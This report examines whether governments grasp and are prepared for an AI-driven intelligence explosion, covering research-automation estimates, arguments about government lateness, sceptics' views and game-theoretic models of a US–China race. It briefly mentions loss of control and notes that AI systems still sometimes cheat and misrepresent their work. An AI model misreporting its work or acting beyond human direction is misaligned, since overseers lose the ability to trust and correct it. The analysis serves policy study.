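# What Governments Know About Superintelligence Risk and How Prepared They Are

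## What it means for a government to be aware and prepared

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but the leading AI companies are trying to automate AI development, and some researchers expect this to speed up progress so much that superintelligence could follow quickly. A government could know of that possibility and still be unable to act on it in time, so awareness and preparedness need separate evidence.

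Two neighbouring terms cause confusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Both terms describe how capable a system is. An intelligence explosion is about speed: an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Engineers could in principle reach AGI, and later superintelligence, through decades of steady work with no explosion on the way. An explosion could also start from systems that excel at AI research and are clumsy at much else. For governments the speed matters at least as much as the destination, because it determines how much warning they get. (US documents hold a trap here: since late September 2026 the federal government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.)

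### How AI research could feed on itself

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add more and better labour. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind a model. An improved model can be used for research almost at once, whereas new chips must first be manufactured. The group includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a commercial interest in the subject and are unusually well placed to observe it.

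The group estimates that OpenAI's computing power alone could add the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a margin of error that runs from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The group calculates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. It divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on one benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or about a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

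Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling a field's research effort doubles the quality of its software, r is 1. If it quadruples the quality, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger workforce, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and when r is below 1, it fades.

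Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

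Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. The next doubling takes about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

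This calculation measures time from full automation, which has not happened. The result also holds only if r does not change and no other bottleneck appears.

### What could stop the loop

Both conditions are open to doubt. The 90% intervals around the three estimates of r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting published papers, which misses ideas that cross from one field into another. They also warn that economists built the underlying model for economies that grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested the model on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

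Computing power is a harder problem, because researchers need it to run experiments and the tenfold calculation leaves it out. Ho and Whitfill tried a standard assumption under which extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, based on how AI companies divide their research spending. Extra labour then counts for only a third as much, which cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. On that assumption, even 1.9 drops to about 0.6 and the loop dies out.

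In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied the same problem using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model gave different answers. Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they must, and the companies hold most of the data that would settle the question.

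Other constraints are less well measured. Some research tasks may resist automation and delay the rest. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many automated researchers are waiting for it. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, though in mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts once these have been checked. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) summarises the position of critics such as François Chollet, who hold that constraints like these will prevent a rapid advance to systems beyond human control.

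The tenfold figure is best taken as a worked example of what r above 1 would imply, and it is weak as a forecast. But the data cannot rule it out, and governments routinely prepare for things on less evidence.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share of its AI research and development that its model Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic made these measurements itself. Its staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude then researched how people had done each kind of task and rated how automated it was, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家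 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

A share of tasks is also different from a gain in speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the gain in speed. Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

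If the loop did take hold, benefits such as new medical cures could arrive years early, but so could dangers, and some defences would not keep up. AI might speed the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine. Humans would also do less of the research, so they would have fewer chances to notice faults in the systems they were building. That raises the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside human direction in a way people cannot reverse. A state or company with a small lead might also turn it into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues allow for milder outcomes too, since AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans generally, which would give society more time.

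### Hearing, believing, planning and being able to act

Someone who says a government "gets it" may mean that its officials have heard of the risk, believe it is real, have a plan, or could carry out the plan. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next.

An official can hear of the risk just by seeing a headline. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the argument publicly eighteen months before Chan and colleagues did. By November 2026, Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication for US federal technology staff, had run Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

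A government body is aware if it knows of the risk and believes in it, meaning that it gives the risk enough weight to affect its decisions. Belief doesn't require certainty, which would be a bad sign in either direction given how widely the estimates of r vary. An official who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in ten and moves money because of it believes in the risk, but one who repeats the warning in speeches and changes nothing does not. This definition also counts informed sceptics as unaware, such as a ministry whose analysts had worked through the computing-power objection and concluded that the odds were negligible. So when officials dismiss the risk, it is worth examining their reasons.

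A government body is prepared if it has the information, plans, people and legal powers to act in time. A plan, which sets out steps and who is to take them, is only one part of this. Acting in time is the hard part. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a decade's worth of progress at today's pace would happen in the year it took to pass a law. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

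The other difficulty is getting information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* admits that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) observed that what outsiders know about the technology and its risks has come mainly from those companies. Because companies use new systems internally first, a government without visibility (the ability to see what is happening inside the companies before a release) might learn of an intelligence explosion only after it had begun.

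A government can have some of the four without the others. One may have a usable power to shut down a data centre under an emergency law that legislators wrote with floods in mind. Another may have believed in the risk and planned for it for years, yet employ no one who could tell whether a company's figures were right.

### Six questions for a policy record

A policy record is any official text or transcript, such as a strategy, order, law, bill, hearing, debate, risk register or charter. Six questions help to classify a record. The first two are about the government's awareness, and the other four are about its preparedness.

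1. *Is there any mention of AI speeding up AI development?* Remarks about "rapid progress" are too vague to count. The text has to refer to the automation of AI research or to the feedback loop.
2. *Is there any mention of loss of control?* Passages on terrorists or criminals using AI concern misuse, where a person is still in charge.
3. *Who is responsible?* A good answer names an office or a post. "The government will monitor developments" names nobody.
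4. *What observation triggers action?* Chan and colleagues suggest watching the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains.
5. *What money and staff follow?*
6. *Is anyone legally bound?* A strategy usually binds no one. A statute can oblige a company to report or an agency to inspect, although existing reporting rules, by Chan and colleagues' account, cover companies' internal use of AI poorly.

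Even specialists struggle with the fourth question. Chan and colleagues concede that it is tricky to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much judgement is needed to apply it. METR's reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If people with access to internal data cannot be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a government's promise to act "when risks become serious" is too vague to establish when it will act.

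### What public records cannot show

Public texts are a skewed sample of what governments know. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do much of their work on strategic technology in secret, so a plan that seems to be missing may exist in classified form. Companies also withhold information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, but readers of a government strategy may not be told that anything was left out.

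Government documents are also a poor guide to what ministers privately believe. A junior drafter can insert a paragraph on loss of control that no minister reads, and a minister who worries mainly about that risk may still sign a strategy devoted to growth and jobs.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Officials who never mention an intelligence explosion may not have heard of it, may have considered it and found it implausible, or may take it seriously but prefer to keep quiet. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could push its rivals to make threats or take pre-emptive action, so a government that expected such a lead would have little reason to say so.

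These gaps affect some of the six questions more than others. Laws that bind private companies are nearly always public, so if the public record contains no such law, probably no company is bound. Budgets and staff numbers are partly public. For awareness, the significance of an omission depends on the kind of document. A national risk register exists to list dangers, so an omission there needs an explanation that an omission from a speech on trade does not.

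## Arguments that governments will be late, and the replies

There are four arguments that governments will respond too late to an intelligence explosion, and each could hold without the others: officials pay it too little attention, they work too slowly, companies hold the evidence, and preparing requires sacrifices now for a benefit that may never come.

### Inattention

Diplomats can take years to negotiate a treaty, and agencies need time to train specialists. Politicians serve terms of several years, so many of those in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may have taken office well before it. If few of them expect one, the negotiations and training will not have begun when it starts.

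The premise about what officials expect comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They find it "remarkable how few key decision-makers have truly woken up" to the possibility, but cite no survey or interviews. Their more useful point is that attention may not come by itself, because if each advance in AI is modest, no single one persuades people that something serious is happening. They call this problem "boiling the frog" and suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 can be compared only loosely with that threshold, because it counts tasks, which may not match labour, and covers one company.

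Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe policymakers who think the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. They also cite an unnamed AI policy adviser's view that, as of June 2025, Congress generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence, though the adviser allowed for important exceptions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave Congress a similar account in 2024. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes her testimony that people in policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy".

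The reply is that officials who disbelieved the claim had already heard it. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) noted that by September 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and President Biden had recounted an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. So the argument is better stated as one about belief, since an official who thinks a company's warning is advertising has no reason to prepare. The argument also rests on reports from 2025 or earlier, and a company's claim to be automating its research is easier to believe once the company publishes figures.

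The disagreement predates OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that his sample represented no particular group. The optimistic case depended on there being visible warning of AI and on elites responding to it well enough. The computer scientist Paul Christiano expected that the approach of human-level AI would become clear some time ahead, perhaps years, and that governments would grow more concerned as it did. He also thought people would already have practised on slightly easier versions of the problem of controlling AI. The cryptographer Wei Dai also imagined steady, visible progress, but thought elites might still not try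 to slow AI down until the last minute, probably too late to make a difference.

Christiano was at least right that there would be warning, since companies now announce how far they have automated their own research. It is not yet clear whether governments can act on that warning quickly enough.

### Speed

An intelligence explosion would speed up AI research, but human deliberation and most government procedures would stay about as slow as they are now. If important decisions then arise faster than governments can make them, officials will make some badly and others too late.

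MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been given only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. Fixed schedules are a more ordinary obstacle. US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must give at least 15 days' public notice.

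*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House task force that began work on AI in October with a 120-day deadline. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, those 120 days would bring as much progress as 1,200 days, or about 3.3 years, at the current pace. A report that was accurate when work on it began would describe systems several generations old by the time it was finished.

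Progress would first have to reach the tenfold pace, which in Chan and colleagues' calculation happens about 17 months after full automation, if r holds and no other bottleneck appears. The 3.3-year figure also assumes that the pace then stays at tenfold for four months, whereas in their equation it keeps rising. At the tenfold point, software quality doubles in about two weeks, and each later doubling takes less time by the same proportion, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about two months. After that, the equation gives infinite progress. Chan and colleagues say that models of this kind break down at that extreme, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The 3.3 years therefore illustrate a steady tenfold pace, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

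The gap is much smaller at present. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is that progress is about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a 120-day review spans what would have been about eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

Governments can also move faster than their normal procedures suggest. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the US response to COVID-19 as an example. As the virus spread in spring 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within a few weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner calls that response late, crude and blunt. At the tenfold pace, though, even three weeks would be enough time for about seven months' worth of progress.

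A better answer is that governments could slow the technology down. Chan and colleagues propose limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and arrangements with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research jobs. A 120-day review is not too slow if the work under review has to wait for it. Governments might also use AI to work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025 rules kept British and American civil servants in sensitive areas from easily using the strongest publicly available models, and that officials could revise those rules well before a crisis. But both remedies depend on someone acting early, so they can't help a government that has ignored the problem.

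### Hidden information

Companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so a government that can't see this internal use is always somewhat behind. The delay matters more as progress speeds up. If companies release systems three months after they start using them, and progress is ten times as fast as it is today, outsiders would be behind by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

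Chan and colleagues find that the reporting laws that do cover internal research don't specify which figures a company must report. One useful figure would be a company's split of research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers, which is needed for a better estimate of r. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test a system before its maker uses it internally, or that auditors work inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and national banks.

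The March 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* replies that governments have less formal ways of finding out. In its example, two officials visit each leading company and ask unofficially to follow its progress. The company would probably agree, because it would know the government could otherwise use existing laws on exports, classified research and defence production against it. The author disclaims any expertise in law and had an AI model draw up the list of statutes, so this account of US powers is only a plausible guess. Most governments could not take this approach, because they have no leading AI company in their country.

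Companies have also volunteered a good deal of information. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, and OpenAI gives a similar account. Ministers who read these statements learn that the change is under way, which weakens the argument that governments will be taken wholly by surprise. But they can't tell from the statements how much faster the research is going, which they would need to know to time a response.

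### Incentives

Officials who believe the warning, have the data and could act quickly may still hold back, because waiting is easier for someone in office now. The costs of preparing fall on this year's budget and on companies that can complain about them. The benefits come only if there is an event that many experts doubt will happen, and a different government may be in office by then.

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) looked for this pattern in history. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, concluded that the 2008 financial crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI successfully. Senior figures such as Larry Summers had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some dangers were no agency's responsibility. The recession then hurt almost every kind of business and worker, including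 many people who could have helped prevent it. Sinick based his impressions mainly on one book by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI said it could not yet reach confident conclusions.

MIRI's study also contains a partial reply. Powerful people have little personal reason to prevent climate change because it will do most of its damage in poor countries, but an AI catastrophe would harm them too. This is partly why Sinick himself is among the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, similarly argued there that everyone has a reason to cooperate because nobody profits if AI kills everyone.

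Self-preservation has a mixed record, however. Sinick looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and thought that leaders had made many poor decisions despite having every personal reason to avoid a nuclear war. Self-preservation can also push states to hurry. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes, imagined a case in which the American and Chinese militaries would both be safer if both built superhuman AI slowly. But each would do better by going fast whatever the other did, so both would go fast. The economist Robin Hanson thought Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but did not explain why. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a reason to doubt them. Superintelligence could create so much wealth that a country would value a guaranteed fifth of it more than a one-in-five chance of having it all. The two countries would then gain by agreeing in advance to share, though MacAskill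 and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such a promise credible.

Disagreement among experts makes it easier for governments to defend waiting. Fisher and Severini trace much of this disagreement to questions that technical knowledge of today's AI cannot settle, such as whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating. If they are right, hiring more engineers as advisers will not produce a consensus, and an official who waits for one may wait too long.

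MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that governments would lose little by making much of the preparation, even if it proved unnecessary. One example is an "if-then commitment", a promise to take a certain measure only if a test reveals a specified danger. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door. This is a good reason to take precautions that have little downside, but a weaker one for measures such as halting a company's most valuable project, because acting on a false alarm would be expensive.

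### The forecast that states will take over

Aschenbrenner agreed in 2024 that Washington was asleep, and predicted that it would wake. He expected large leaps in capability, together with some frightening demonstration such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to turn the mood in Washington sombre around 2026 or 2027. Some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The companies would not necessarily become state property. They might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a core team of a few hundred researchers moved to a secure location. Another chapter of *Situational Awareness* predicts that the same leaps will alert the Chinese leadership. (All this talk of waking assumes that a state has a single mind, which is open to question.)

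His main precedent is the atomic bomb, which the American government was slow to pursue. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, officials formed an advisory committee that achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort did not begin until that December. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year.

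Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" again. He leaves open whether it will understand what is happening a couple of years before an intelligence explosion or in the middle of one. He therefore disagrees with people who think states will not get involved at all, but his forecast offers little reassurance to anyone worried that they will be late.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* predicts that states will want control of AGI once they see it as a route to power, but may be slower to see the danger in the technology itself. A state could therefore take over its leading AI companies and still have no plan for losing control of the AI. State control could reduce the number of AGI projects, making a reckless one less likely, but it could also start a race between rival governments.

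### The sceptics' case

Sceptics say governments had good reasons to pay little attention to superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2023 that the case for concern extrapolated from a recent trend that might not last, and that leaders with limited attention and money would neglect more certain problems if they acted on it. He cited the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to models more powerful than any then in use and so did little about the reliability of products already coming to market. He also opposed requiring companies to get a licence before training advanced models, because he thought this would hold back small firms and open-source developers.

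Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed the turn away from existential risk at that year's Paris AI summit. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, so there was still plenty of time. It also argued that progress had slowed, and cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It did accept that the extreme risks would need attention eventually.

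*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, is the best-known statement of the sceptical position. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools. They think society has time to adapt, and that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence could do more harm than good.

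The Brookings claim about research is out of date. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline has produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Progress has sped up rather than slowed, with the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubling about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before that. The survey result is weaker evidence than it seemed, because it concerned general intelligence, which an intelligence explosion does not require.

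Other sceptical premises have not been refuted. In September 2026 GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and AI systems still sometimes cheat and misrepresent their work. The computing-power objection is unresolved, and slow adoption remains a strong argument. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval would still take time.

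The sceptics' argument about costs is a serious objection to licences and to sweeping powers over AI companies. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. The argument is a much weaker objection to requiring the few leading companies to report how much of their research AI does. O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence for superintelligence might one day emerge, and such reports are one way a government would learn of it.

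### Observations that would count against each side

The strongest evidence against the claim that governments will be late would be a government acting on a company's internal data before any public shock. For example, officials might obtain a company's research figures, see that it had crossed an agreed threshold, and make it delay its next system until they had reviewed it. One such case would weaken both the argument from speed and the argument from hidden information. Speeches about superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, since the sceptics never denied that leaders had heard of it.

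The argument from speed also depends on whether progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. If AI's share of research at leading companies rose from about a quarter to nearly all of it, but progress stayed at around twice the earlier pace, then computing power or something else would be limiting progress. A 120-day review would still be tolerable, and the sceptics could claim to have been right about the question that mattered most for policy. If the pace rose along with AI's share, they would lose their best reason for waiting. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months, and whether it does will be an earlier test.

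Aschenbrenner's forecast will have been wrong if, by the end of 2028, AI is doing most AI research and the leading companies still run their own projects without the government. But it would be hard to show that he was wrong, because he allows for a government project "in some form", including defence contracting, and so could count almost any large military contract as a success. A stricter test is whether anyone in government can order a company to stop a training run.

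## Whether a state can be treated as a single actor

The claim that Washington will "wake up" to superintelligence relies on the single-actor assumption, which treats a government as one decision-maker with one set of beliefs. Arguments about a race to superintelligence usually add an awareness assumption, that states understand what superintelligence would mean for their power and survival. Either assumption can be false when the other is true. A dictator could control every AI laboratory in the country and know nothing about superintelligence, and a government full of well-informed officials might never agree on what to do.

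### Where the race arguments depend on these assumptions

Supporters of racing to build superintelligence argue that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, so the United States must build it before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this argument requires states to be fairly rational and to know what is at stake, since a state unaware of the advantage would have no motive to race for it. The paper adopts these premises only for the sake of argument, to show that racing is unwise even on its supporters' own terms.

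If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, an informed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would also endanger the state that built it if its builders lost control. Even under firm control, it would give the few people in command enough power to overthrow their own country's institutions. (That last danger fits badly with the single-actor assumption, because it exists only if those people's interests differ from the rest of the state's.) An informed state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

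*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on awareness for a different reason, since its proposal works only if states notice each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and could move on to hidden tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

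This requirement is demanding, and they add two more. Each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on, and the most dangerous AI must stay in the hands of rational actors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, says more briefly that the deterrence regime would come about if all the relevant actors were in this strategic position "and realize it".

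It is also unclear whom the threat would deter. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies are already funding several efforts to build superintelligence. An American president might understand a Chinese threat perfectly, but company executives decide whether to start a training run. They might not notice covert sabotage, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons and engineers might mistake an attack for a software fault and start again.

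*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a game theory paper from the American research organisation RAND, explicitly assumes that each country decides how fast its companies develop AGI, and that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. In the model, a country gains by racing against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of getting it second, x is the cautious country's chance of getting it first anyway, and c is the harm to each country from the dangers that racing creates.

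Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from racing is 2. If the countries put c at 1, each will race whatever the other does. If they put it at 3, both would prefer to go slowly together, provided each trusts the other to do so. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous "the country" believes AGI to be, but people within a real government may disagree about that. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) still uses this simplification, with the United States and China as its two main players. In its simplest version, each sabotages the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

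### If both states are aware, or one, or neither

If states are single actors and both sides understand the prize and the danger, Katzke and Futerman expect them to prefer restraint and to need only a way to check on each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes this by comparing AGI with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the upfront cost. A more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify a strike, so fear of war helps to keep the peace.

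With AGI, a state that holds back is still exposed to its rival's accident. The harm from a disaster counts against waiting as much as against racing, so two governments could race even if both were terrified of it. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a rival who sees restraint has no reason to race, so holding back does reduce the danger. The disagreement is over whether one state's restraint changes what the other does.

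A state can also recognise what it could gain from superintelligence but not the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show why this matters. The model assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. It measures the harm from that loss, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and the paper stresses that states act on the harm as they perceive it. The paper's formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. When C is above about 1.6, each state should pause if its rival does. A state should pause even while its rival races only if C is above about 8.9.

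Suppose one government puts C at 5 and the other at 0.5. The second government races. The first would have joined a mutual pause, but 5 is well below 8.9, so it races too. In this model, a government that dismisses the danger can lead one that takes it seriously to race. Roussel and colleagues used the same C for both states and left differing beliefs to future work.

A rival that hasn't recognized the strategic value of superintelligence has no reason to attack anyone's project to build it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state then has no reason to race either, because its motive for racing was to beat that rival. This is right for a state that wants only security, which is how they model states. But a state that wanted to dominate others would have its best opportunity while they were unaware of that value. It probably couldn't keep them unaware for long, since they could detect a large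 project from its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

Deterrence is worse off when only one side is aware of the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect sabotage if even one rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A leading state that had never considered the risks of superintelligence could have a data centre sabotaged for crossing a line it did not know existed. It would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and might retaliate.

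Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it likely that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. One benefit they see is that leaders are unlikely to start a preventive war over something they do not believe in. But the same leaders would underestimate the risk of losing control. Ignorance on both sides also does not stop companies from racing each other.

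In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND believes that neither side currently expects a sudden shift in power, though the evidence about Beijing is mostly second-hand. This reassures Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps that never give anyone total advantage. On this view, there would also be no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so a government that wrongly expected a sudden leap might still attack. Such a leap might also be a real possibility if the calculations about an intelligence explosion are even roughly right.

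### Allison and the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known criticism of the single-actor assumption comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways in a 1969 article and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. His rational actor model, the usual explanation, explains a government's action as a sensible means to a goal it was pursuing. His organisational process model explains the action as the output of large organisations following their routines. His governmental politics model explains it as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things and have different amounts of power.

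Allison compared watching a state's actions to watching a chess game without seeing the players. The moves might come from a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by habit, or from several people bargaining over every turn, though an observer would naturally assume that one person was following a plan.

The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but then built the launch sites without camouflage, in a pattern that American analysts recognised from the air. Allison's explanation is that different organisations did the two jobs, each following its own routines. Those that handled the shipping had routines for secrecy, while the force that built the sites had previously built them only inside the Soviet Union, where it had not needed to hide them, and it built them the same way in Cuba. The inconsistency is baffling if a single mind planned the whole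 operation, and some people wondered whether Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles.

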